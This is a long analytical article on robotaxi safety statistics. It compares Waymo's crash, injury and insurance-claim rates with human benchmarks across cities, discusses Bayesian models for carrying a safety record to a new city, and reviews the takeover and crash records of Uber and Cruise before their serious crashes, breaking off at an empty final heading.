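Waymo counts any alleged injury, however minor, which raises its own rate. It also raises the human rate by adding the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported and by giving more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend their time. These adjustments happen to offset one another almost exactly. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would be 74%.

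Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* overlooked that correction when it suggested that robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures indicate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo has already adjusted the injury figure for this underreporting. The argument has some force for airbag and serious-injury crashes, where the company makes no correction, although people are presumably less likely to leave those unreported.

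Airbag crashes are a useful check on the other results. An airbag opens whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty Waymos cannot explain a low rate, and no one has to decide whether a sore neck counts as an injury. Waymo had about 79 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, again 82% fewer than the 436 expected from human drivers. It had no such crashes without another vehicle involved, compared with 54 expected from the benchmark.

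Waymo's most impressive result, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, may shrink somewhat as police reports come in. Waymo requests these reports to confirm how badly someone was hurt, and marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication. The count of three serious crashes may therefore omit some recent ones. Six more would still leave Waymo 84% below the benchmark.

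All these rates include crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 of the company's worst crashes from several months up to mid-2025. Arguably the clearest case against Waymo was a crash in Austin, where a front wheel came off and a passenger suffered a minor injury. Waymo's software had nothing to do with that crash, but crash rates should include mechanical failures because passengers have as much reason to care about them as about software failures.

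### What insurers paid for

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers using third-party liability claims instead of police reports. These are claims that other people make against a driver after damage or an injury. An initial study of 3.8 million miles found that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

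The later study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This is a harder test, because newer cars have better safety equipment and fewer claims. Waymo's advantage barely changed, with a claim rate 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injuries. Older cars are therefore unlikely to explain much of the human drivers' higher crash rate.

Liability claims can capture minor crashes that drivers never report to the police, because the owner of a damaged car may still seek payment. But they overrepresent crashes for which the robotaxi was responsible, since someone who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo will not usually have a claim against it. Because other motorists cause many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction in claims should be larger than the reduction in crashes. A company with video from every side of the car may also be better able than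 an ordinary motorist to defeat a doubtful claim.

Chen and Shladover criticised the first study on other grounds. Insurers do not know how far their customers drive, so Swiss Re had to estimate the human mileage, and any error in that estimate makes the human claim rate wrong. The study also combined San Francisco and Phoenix, which are very different places to drive. Errors of this kind would have to be large to explain the reduction of about 90% in the later study, but the mileage is still an estimate.

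### A less favourable comparison, with Uber drivers

Professional drivers might be a fairer benchmark for robotaxis than drivers in general, because robotaxis, like taxis, stop at the kerb throughout the day and drive most where passenger demand is highest. Waymo responds that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

Chen and Shladover, at the University of California, Berkeley, found one year of usable data. Uber had given the California Public Utilities Commission an almost complete record of its trips and crashes for 2020. Lyft's record was only 30% complete, and by the following year both companies had blacked out much of their trip data. The researchers added up Uber trips that began and ended in San Francisco and compared the drivers' crash rate with those of automated cars in the same city, leaving out freeways.

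One study found that test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile as Uber's drivers. Driverless Waymos crashed less often between March 2022 and August 2023, and driverless Cruise cars crashed more often. The study concluded that the samples were still too small to say whether the automated systems were more or less safe than human drivers in San Francisco.

These results are much less favorable to the technology than Waymo's, but they are also older and weaker evidence. The human data come from the first year of the pandemic, when traffic was far from normal. The automated cars' reports covered any property damage, while Uber drivers may well have left minor crashes unreported, which would make the human crash rate look lower than it was. The study is still useful because it compared two robotaxi companies on the same streets against the same benchmark and got opposite results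 for them.

### Zoox, Tesla and the missing miles

According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, so nobody can repeat the IIHS calculation for another company.

Teoh's team found 53 Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which ten were at least possibly police-reportable. In one of the ten, the Zoox car struck the other party. Comparing these ten crashes with the human rate requires knowing how far the cars drove. If they drove 5 million miles, the rate would be 2.0 per million miles, half the human rate, but if they drove 1.5 million, it would be 6.7, well above the human rate.

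California's test mileage figures could narrow the range, but the federal file covers crashes in every state. Even if Zoox had driven exactly 2.5 million miles, ten crashes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 1.9 to 7.4 per million miles, a range that includes the human figure. The federal data also list none of the 53 as driverless, so they cannot show how Zoox's cars behave with nobody at the wheel.

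Tesla's record has the same gap. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a defence of Waymo's data, quotes an interviewee who calls Waymo "clearly more transparent than Tesla". Anyone who publishes a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis has to estimate the mileage, perhaps from a remark by the company or a guess at how many cars are running and for how many hours. An analyst who assumes three times as many miles as another will get a third of the crash rate from the same reports.

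Estimates can also differ because of the benchmark. Comparing every report Tesla files with police-reported human crashes gives an alarming figure, as it does for Waymo. Excluding minor crashes gives a lower one. The count may include crashes with an employee aboard to supervise, and reports from after June 2025 are not comparable with Waymo's totals from earlier years. These problems don't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are dangerous or safe, but they do mean that a published crash rate for them depends mostly on the assumptions behind it.

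*Where ADS Crashes Differ* needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types in the federal reports with the mix for human drivers. If a fleet is especially good at avoiding collisions at junctions, these should make up a smaller share of its crashes, and the study's findings agree in direction with Waymo's results by crash type. But the mix does not show the overall crash rate, since it would stay the same if a company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every type. The study is also restricted to driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, and in Teoh's sample from those years every such crash was Waymo's or Cruise's. The method could be applied to any company, but so far it has revealed little about Zoox or Tesla.

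Some of the public argument over robotaxi safety comes from treating all the companies as one. In January 2026, Bloomberg's sceptical feature *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answered the question in its headline with "We Don't Know". The Argument's headline says that we absolutely do know. Taken literally, the two headlines are compatible, because the first is about autonomous vehicles and the second is about Waymos. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets the cars have driven, but hardly any evidence of this kind for the rest of the industry.

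Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report mileage by month and place, separating supervised from driverless driving. They also want one main record for each crash and a ban on redacting whole narratives. Their own method, in which three people read every report, will soon become impractical as fleets grow. California's new mileage reports could supply the missing mileage data for that state if the DMV publishes them in enough detail.

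## Carrying a safety record to a new city

When a robotaxi company opens in a new city, it has no driverless record there, so people have to judge its cars by how they drove elsewhere. How much that record should count depends on how certain it is that the new city is no more dangerous for the cars. Even a small doubt can add millions of miles to the driving needed to show that the cars are safe.

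### A model of two cities

Zhao and colleagues extended their conservative Bayesian method to a company that has driven in City A without a death and wants to open in City B. The company has to show, with 95% confidence, that its car will kill no more people per mile in City B than human drivers do. As in the one-city version, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car's death rate in City A meets the engineering goal of one-hundredth of the human rate. For City B, the assessor starts only with some level of confidence that the car is no more dangerous there than in City A, based on a comparison of the two cities' roads, traffic and weather.

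Once the car has driven the 69 million death-free miles that support the claim in City A, the distance still needed in City B depends on the comparison:

| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous | Death-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If an assessor is completely confident that City A's safety record applies in City B, miles driven in either city count equally as evidence. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required, which is more than Waymo had driven in Austin by March 2026, a year after it opened there.

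The doubt costs so much because the least favourable prior puts all of it on a car that is almost perfect in City A but very slightly deadlier than human drivers in City B. Such a car would almost never kill anyone in City A, so a clean record there does nothing to rule it out. With 80% confidence in the comparison, the possibilities have these weights:

| Possibility | Before driving | After 69 million clean miles in City A |
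|---|---|---|
| Safe in both cities | 70 | 69.5 |
| Too dangerous in both cities | 10 | 4.7 |
| Almost perfect in City A, too dangerous in City B | 20 | 20 |

The odds that the car is safe in City B are then 69.5 to 24.7, or 2.8 to 1. Clean miles in City B have to raise these odds almost sevenfold to reach the required 19 to 1. With 99% confidence, the last row starts at 1 instead of 20, and the odds after City A are about 15 to 1.

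In general, let *c* be the confidence in the comparison, *p* the human death rate, and *a* and *b* the clean miles in the two cities. Leaving out the tiny chance that a car meeting the goal would have killed someone, the odds that the car is safe in City B are

(*c* − 0.1) × exp(*pb*) / (0.1 × exp(−*pa*) + 1 − *c*)

More driving in City A reduces the first term in the denominator but does not change 1 − *c*. At 99% confidence this hardly matters, because after about 93 million clean miles in City A the company needs none in City B. At 80%, no record in City A can raise the odds above 3.5 to 1, so the company always needs at least 160 million clean miles in City B.

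Beyond about 360 million miles in City A, the mileage required in City B slowly starts to rise again, by about a million miles for every additional 100 million in City A. A car that only just meets the goal would still kill someone about every 9 billion miles, so a very long clean record makes it slightly more likely that the car is the almost perfect one, which in this prior is the one that fails in City B. Zhao's group calls this the "too good to be true" stage.

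Oddly, 170 million is also far more than the 69 million miles the company would have needed if it had ignored City A and started afresh in City B. According to the group, this is because starting afresh assumes 90% confidence in the engineering goal in City B itself, which is a stronger assumption than 80% confidence in a comparison. So a company with direct evidence about City B, perhaps from simulating its streets, should use it.

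*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds that kind of evidence to the model. In its example, a car moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer in the same city, and its record is measured in driving scenarios instead of miles. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets a reliability target in each half of the year, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are hazardous compared with 14% in winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84.4% confident in the car if it has no winter record and 89.9% confident if it also has 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios.

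Those 1,000 winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, so each is worth about an eighth of a summer scenario on average, and each additional one adds less. The numbers are illustrative, but the example is favorable because the car moves to easier conditions. For a fleet moving from Phoenix to Denver, where conditions are harder, 90% confidence would be much harder to justify. Both models also assume unchanged software and no failures so far, and neither assumption holds for Waymo.

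### Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles

Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough to compare between cities directly. Teoh and colleagues broke down their count of police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 by city. The intervals below follow from the number of Waymo crashes in each:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
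|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 0.7–1.6 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 1.0–2.3 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 0.4–2.5 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 million | 3.60 | 0.4–13 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo's crash rate was similar in the first three cities, and chance could explain the differences. But the human crash rate was almost twice as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco. If human drivers in San Francisco had crashed as often as those in Phoenix, Waymo's same San Francisco crash rate would have been 66% lower than theirs instead of 35% lower.

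Different reporting rules may explain part of the gap between the human crash rates. Arizona requires a police report when damage reaches $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000, so Arizona's records should include more minor crashes. Teoh's group tested the effect of this difference but did not adjust the published rates for it. The human data fit this explanation, since only 29% of the recorded crashes in Phoenix hurt anyone, compared with 41% in Austin, 44% in Los Angeles and 53% in San Francisco. But the threshold cannot explain all of the gap, because Los Angeles and San Francisco have the same one and the human rate in Los Angeles was two-thirds higher.

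Counting only injury crashes avoids much of this problem, and by that measure San Francisco no longer looks unusual. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate in Phoenix, 76% below in San Francisco and 77% below in Los Angeles, though these figures are based on only seven, five and two Waymo crashes.

Estimates of human mileage can also shift a city's result. Between 2023 and 2024, the official figure rose from 8.2 to 10.5 billion miles in San Francisco and fell from 24.3 to 19.8 billion in Phoenix. The number of human crashes barely changed in either city, so the calculated human crash rate per mile fell 25% in San Francisco and rose 22% in Phoenix. If these changes reflect errors in the mileage estimates, the errors largely cancel out in a four-city average but not in a comparison for one city.

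Waymo's own figures rank the cities differently. The company's human benchmark, which is weighted towards busy districts, is very high in San Francisco, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark there, the largest reduction of any city it reports on. The smallest is 65%, in Los Angeles. San Francisco can therefore be Waymo's best city or, excluding Austin, its worst, depending on how one counts crashes and measures human driving.

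### Two crashes in Austin

The Austin result attracted more attention than it deserved. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, presented the city as an exception to Waymo's good record. Even the size of the gap depends on rounding, with 3% in the paper and 4% in IIHS's own summary, which matches the unrounded rates.

Waymo's record in Austin is too short to show whether its driverless cars were safer than human drivers there. The cars had two crashes in the 555,000 miles they drove by the end of 2024, and human drivers would have been expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. One crash fewer would have put Waymo 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so its true rate could have been anywhere from one-eighth of the human rate to almost four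 times that rate. Even if the cars' true rate in Austin was the same as in the other three cities, they had about a one-in-six chance of two or more crashes.

Waymo opened its Austin service to the public in March 2025 and published detailed crash figures for the city that December, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 its cars had driven 21.1 million miles there, 38 times as far as in the IIHS study. They had been in about 11 crashes with a reported injury, compared with 68 expected from human drivers, and in about five that set off an airbag, compared with 49. These outcomes differ from police-reportable crashes, and Teoh's team had found no Waymo injury crashes in Austin. Still, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers do would be very unlikely to have so few injury and airbag crashes.

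A fleet might do worse in its first months in a city, before its engineers have found the awkward junctions. There seems to be no published study of this, but Waymo's cumulative totals allow a rough one. Subtracting the Waymo figures to December 2025 from those to June 2026 leaves the most recent six months:

| City | Injury crashes to December 2025 | Per million miles | Injury crashes, January–June 2026 | Per million miles |
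|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40 | 0.58 | 12 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 41 | 0.77 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 7 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.39 |

Austin's rate fell by 40%, but with 11 crashes split over two nearly equal distances, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven more than half the time. The rate also fell in the three older cities, where adjustment to a new city could not be the cause. Better software could explain a fall in all four cities at once, as could injury claims from recent months that had not yet come in.

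The IIHS data show the same pattern earlier on. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco fell from 2.44 per million miles in 2023, when it had driven little there, to 1.41 in 2024. In Phoenix, where it had offered public service since 2020, the rate fell almost as steeply, from 1.53 to 0.96. Any added risk from being new to a city is too small to see in these figures.

Raw crash counts can make robotaxis look less safe even as their crash rate falls. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as the fleet grew, even though the rate per mile had fallen and most of the crashes were minor. Robotaxi crashes will almost always increase in a city that has just opened to the service, because the cars drive farther every month.

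### Predicting one city from the others

Atlanta, where Waymo opened its service in 2025, is the newest city with a published crash rate. Waymo did not add the city to its comparison with human drivers until June 2026 because its cars had driven too little there. By the end of that month, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles there and been in about seven injury crashes, 87% fewer than the human benchmark.

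With five cities, one can ask how well the other four would have predicted each of them. One way is to assume that Waymo's own injury crash rate carries over. Another is to assume that its percentage advantage over human drivers does. The table applies both to Waymo's figures to June 2026:

| City | Actual injury crashes | Predicted from Waymo's rate elsewhere | Predicted from its advantage elsewhere |
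|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 67 | 28 |
| San Francisco | 55 | 56 | 150 |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 41 | 24 |
| Austin | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 7 | 6 | 10 |

Waymo's injury crash rate in other cities predicts its rate in a new one fairly well. The largest error is for Los Angeles, where Waymo had 41% more injury crashes than its rate in the other cities predicted, too many to attribute to chance. Its percentage advantage over human drivers is a much poorer guide, because human benchmarks differ more than threefold between these cities while Waymo's rates differ less than twofold. A mayor should therefore not expect exactly the 82% reduction in injury crashes reported elsewhere.

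This test is easier than a real forecast because all the data come from overlapping years and from surface streets in cities with little snow. It also covers only crashes that hurt someone. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions reports of the cars driving past stopped school buses, into an active crime scene and into floodwater in Atlanta, but such incidents may not appear in an injury rate.

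Insurers must set a price before a fleet has driven its first mile in a city, so they have to forecast its crash rate there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a standard insurance method to make this forecast. The method estimates a city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own rate and the average for all cities, and the city's own rate gets more weight as its record grows. Applied to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, it gives Phoenix's own record a weight of only 46%, despite an estimated 47 million miles, and Austin's 12%.

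Austin again has the highest crash rate in Jang's raw data, this time because its mileage is underestimated. The rate is 10.2 crashes per million miles, compared with 7.2 in Los Angeles, 7.0 in San Francisco and 2.9 in Phoenix. Jang divided Waymo's total mileage for the period among the cities according to their share of all the miles the company had ever driven, which gives too few miles to cities where the fleet has grown fast. This method assigns Austin 7.3 million miles, but Waymo's figures show that its cars drove 5.1 million there in the first three months of 2026 alone. The true distance was probably about twice Jang's estimate, which would lower Austin's rate to around 5, close to the average.

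Jang then left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A single average rate predicted poorly. It implies about 345 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134, though the mileage estimates probably exaggerate this error. Models that allowed for differences between cities did much better, largely because they forecast wider ranges. Jang also tried to narrow these ranges by measuring how similar the cities are in their streets, population and past fatal crashes. This did not improve the forecasts, and simulations suggested that a company would have to operate in about 12 cities before such a measure reliably showed a benefit.

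For three cities without a record, the model gives these forecasts:

| City | Most similar city | Forecast crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 |

The central forecasts look too low, since the lowest rate in any of the four existing cities was 2.9. They seem to leave out the effect of the software version that had driven most of the miles, which is roughly a sixfold increase in the model. The widths of the intervals are more informative. The upper end of Miami's interval is about 250 times the lower end, and a million miles of local driving would change the forecast a great deal. The central estimate would drop to 0.30 with no crashes and rise to 2.13 with three.

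Denver has the narrowest interval because its street layout resembles Austin's and Phoenix's. It is also the only one of the three cities where the cars will have to drive in snow, which is almost absent from their published record. The model has weather variables for rain and fog but not for snow, so Denver's narrow interval does not account for this hazard.

### How companies prepare for a new city

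Companies try to find such problems before passengers do. Waymo maps a city and drives it with safety drivers, then begins service on a small scale. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how the company entered Austin with extensive simulation, structured road trials and a limited service area, which it widened as the data confirmed that the cars could handle local traffic. Waymo based each expansion on numerical performance thresholds. Tesla also began with a small fleet in Austin in June 2025 and kept an employee in the passenger seat.

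Waymo began carrying invited riders in Dallas in February 2026. It carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list before opening the service to the general public on 4 August. It left airport terminals and freeways for later, with driverless tests on each before carrying passengers there.

A statistical argument supports growing in steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits its early driving and expands as it builds up a clean record. By the 3/*r* rule, a fleet that has driven *n* miles without a serious crash should have no more than about three in the next *n*. A company that pauses to check its results each time its mileage doubles therefore keeps the likely harm small, even if the city is much more dangerous than expected.

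A staged rollout works best for hazards that are present from the start. A service that opens in summer can pass every stage before its first icy morning, and the whole fleet will then encounter ice at once. Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads in San Antonio and with school buses in Austin after starting driverless service in those cities.

The public usually learns a city's crash rate long after the service opens there. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) counted ten American cities with a public Waymo service in early 2026, including Miami. The service has since reached 14, but Waymo publishes mileage and crash rates for only five. The federal crash file contains reports from Dallas, Houston, Orlando, Nashville and elsewhere, but nobody can turn them into rates without mileage.

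Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, or to other companies. Waymo argues that good results in one city after another show that its safety case process works and should work in new areas. The results from Austin and Atlanta support that argument for ordinary injury crashes on snowless surface streets. Denver, which opened in September 2026, will be a harder test. Austin's first detailed figures came out nine months after its public opening, and Atlanta's after about a year. On the same schedule, Denver's would appear between June and September 2027, after Waymo's first winter there.

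## The records of Uber and Cruise before their serious crashes

Before their serious crashes, Uber had one of the worst takeover records in the industry and Cruise had one of the best. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the street. According to Teoh and colleagues, these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved.

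### Uber's takeovers before March 2018

A year before the Tempe crash, reporters obtained some of Uber's internal figures. In one week of March 2017, its cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on a straight road in Scottsdale and 1.3 miles on a loop at Arizona State University, according to Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Fortune (2017) reported an overall average of 0.8 miles between interventions that month, or 200 miles between critical ones. Just after the crash, 12News, citing the New York Times, reported that Uber's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo's cars had averaged 5,595 miles per disengagement in California in 2017, according to Waymo (2019).

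Uber and Waymo counted different things, so the roughly 430-fold difference between 13 and 5,595 miles is not a fair comparison. Uber's figure could include a car handing back control near the end of a trip. Waymo left out routine switches to manual driving, which by its own account numbered "in the many thousands" a year. Comparing Uber's critical interventions with Waymo's reported disengagements is fairer. Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 636,000 miles in the year to November 2016, or one every 5,129 miles, so Uber's cars needed urgent help about 26 times as often. Harder streets may explain some of this difference, since Fortune noted that Uber drove many of its miles in urban Pittsburgh, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

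In early 2018, the public had only the figures leaked the previous year. Arizona did not require disengagement reports, and Uber did not have to file any in California until 2019.

Another warning came in December 2016, when Uber cars ran red lights in San Francisco. The company blamed a safety driver, but it later emerged that the software had been driving (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). Days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, warned senior colleagues in an email that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February. He wrote that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles", which is about 67 collisions per million miles (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*).

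Uber's formal crash record looked much better. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber, and in two a pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. In the other two, the Uber hit a bent bollard in one, and its driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle into a parked car in the other. Miller's email implies about 14 damaged cars in February 2018 alone, so he probably also counted crashes that happened while a person was driving.

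### The crash in Tempe

The crash list comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 45 mph. Its sensors included radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and they detected her 5.6 seconds before impact:

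| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
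| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along another lane, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

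When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software was designed to slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the automation was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

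The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

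### How much the takeover record foretold

Uber's high intervention rate correctly indicated that its cars depended heavily on their safety drivers. If the cars still needed a critical intervention every 200 miles, as in March 2017, a driver who looked away 34% of the time would have been looking away at such a moment about once every 590 miles. Uber's cars may have improved by 2018, and not every missed intervention would have ended in a crash, but Uber still had good reason to watch its drivers closely.

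Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video. It still caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The intervention rate could not measure the risk from distracted operators.

The total also didn't distinguish between types of failure. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles, and safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber therefore had many opportunities to find the problem. A count of takeovers involving such pedestrians would have been much more useful than the average distance between all interventions.

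A poor takeover record did not always lead to a serious crash. Apple's cars needed a takeover every 1.1 miles in California in 2018, according to Axios' *By the numbers* (2019), yet they had only one reported crash in about 88,000 test miles there between 2015 and 2019. Uber's fleet was already driving about that many miles a month in March 2017. The number of times a safety driver has to save the car depends on both the takeover rate and the mileage, so Uber was running a far larger risk.

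### Cruise's disengagements and driverless miles

Cruise's disengagement record improved enormously in the years before its crash. The first three figures below come from Fortune, Claims Journal and Axios, and the last two from Cruise's own filings with the California DMV:

| Reporting year | Cruise's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 |
| 2017 | 1,250 |
| 2018 | 5,205 |
| 2021 | 41,719 |
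| 2022 | 95,901 |

Cruise's 2022 figure, the last published before the crash, is based on nine disengagements in 863,111 miles. In 2021, Cruise had driven more than five times as far between disengagements as Waymo, so anyone who used these figures to choose the safer company would have chosen Cruise.

By the autumn of 2023, Cruise said its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a safety driver. That was enough for a useful estimate of how often they had ordinary crashes.

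### Cruise's comparison with ride-hail drivers

In April 2023, Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with more than 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. It claimed 65% fewer collisions, 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the primary contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. According to Chen and Shladover, the human benchmark came from two studies of leased ride-hail cars. The University of Michigan followed 1,149 cars, Virginia Tech followed 89, and Cruise funded the work.

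The Michigan study gave 36.2 crashes per million miles and the Virginia Tech study gave 50.5. The researchers combined them in a statistical model and got about 65, higher than either study's figure. That could be correct if each study missed crashes that the other counted, but it could also reflect double counting, as Chen and Shladover suspect.

A reduction of 65% from this benchmark implies that Cruise's cars had about 23 collisions in their first million miles. How good that looks depends on the choice of human drivers:

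| Human drivers in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Cruise's 23 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ride-hail benchmark | 65 | 65% lower |
| Virginia Tech cars only | 50.5 | 54% lower |
| Michigan cars only | 36.2 | 36% lower |
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 15.5 | 48% higher |

The Uber figure is probably too low, so the comparison does not show whether Cruise's cars had more or fewer minor collisions than human drivers.

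The injury claim had a different weakness, which was the small number of crashes behind it. The study assumed that any impact at 5 mph or more carried a meaningful risk of injury, which gave a human rate of 11.8 such crashes per million miles. A 74% reduction leaves about three per million miles for Cruise, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 25% to 95%.

Chen and Shladover found 44 driverless Cruise crashes in 727,066 miles in San Francisco, or about 61 per million miles, compared with 14 per million for Waymo. This is a much higher rate than Cruise's own figures imply. Their mileage for Cruise seems too low, because it runs to August 2023 but is less than the million driverless miles Cruise had announced six months earlier. Later data from Teoh and colleagues fit Cruise's own figure better, with 112 driverless Cruise crashes of any severity, which over 5 million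 miles is about 22 per million. Cruise apparently counted its crashes correctly but chose a very generous benchmark to compare them with.

### The crashes behind the average

The federal crash reports contained a better warning. Teoh's team later read the narratives and judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes to be at least possibly police-reportable. Thirty-eight of these happened in 2023, and Cruise stopped driverless operation that October.

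| Driverless crashes, 2021–2024 | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the study | 112 | 372 |
| At least possibly police-reportable | 41 | 64 |
| Clearly police-reportable | 27 | 25 |
| Approximate driverless miles | 5 million | 50 million |

Cruise had more crashes that were clearly police-reportable than Waymo did, in about a tenth of the distance. Some of this gap reflects where the cars drove, since 32 of Cruise's 41 crashes happened in San Francisco, compared with 25 of Waymo's 64. But Cruise also looks worse than human drivers in San Francisco, who had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, 32 crashes would correspond to about 13 million miles, far more than Cruise had driven in all its cities together.

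Other drivers were responsible for most of these crashes. Teoh's team judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in nine of its 41 crashes (22%), compared with 16% for Waymo. T-bone collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's. These differences are less worrying than the difference in the overall crash rate.

The classification dates from 2026, but most of the underlying reports were public in 2023 and Cruise had announced its total mileage, so someone could have made a rough version of this comparison before October. Chen and Shladover submitted the first draft of their study two months before the crash. A published crash rate could have shown that Cruise's cars were crashing too often, while its disengagement rate suggested the opposite.

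By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year in which driverless Cruise and Waymo cars interfered with its crews. That month, about ten Cruise cars stalled and blocked streets in North Beach, and another collided with a fire engine. The DMV then had Cruise halve its operating fleet. None of these incidents would have appeared in a disengagement rate, and most would not have counted as crashes.

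### The crash in San Francisco

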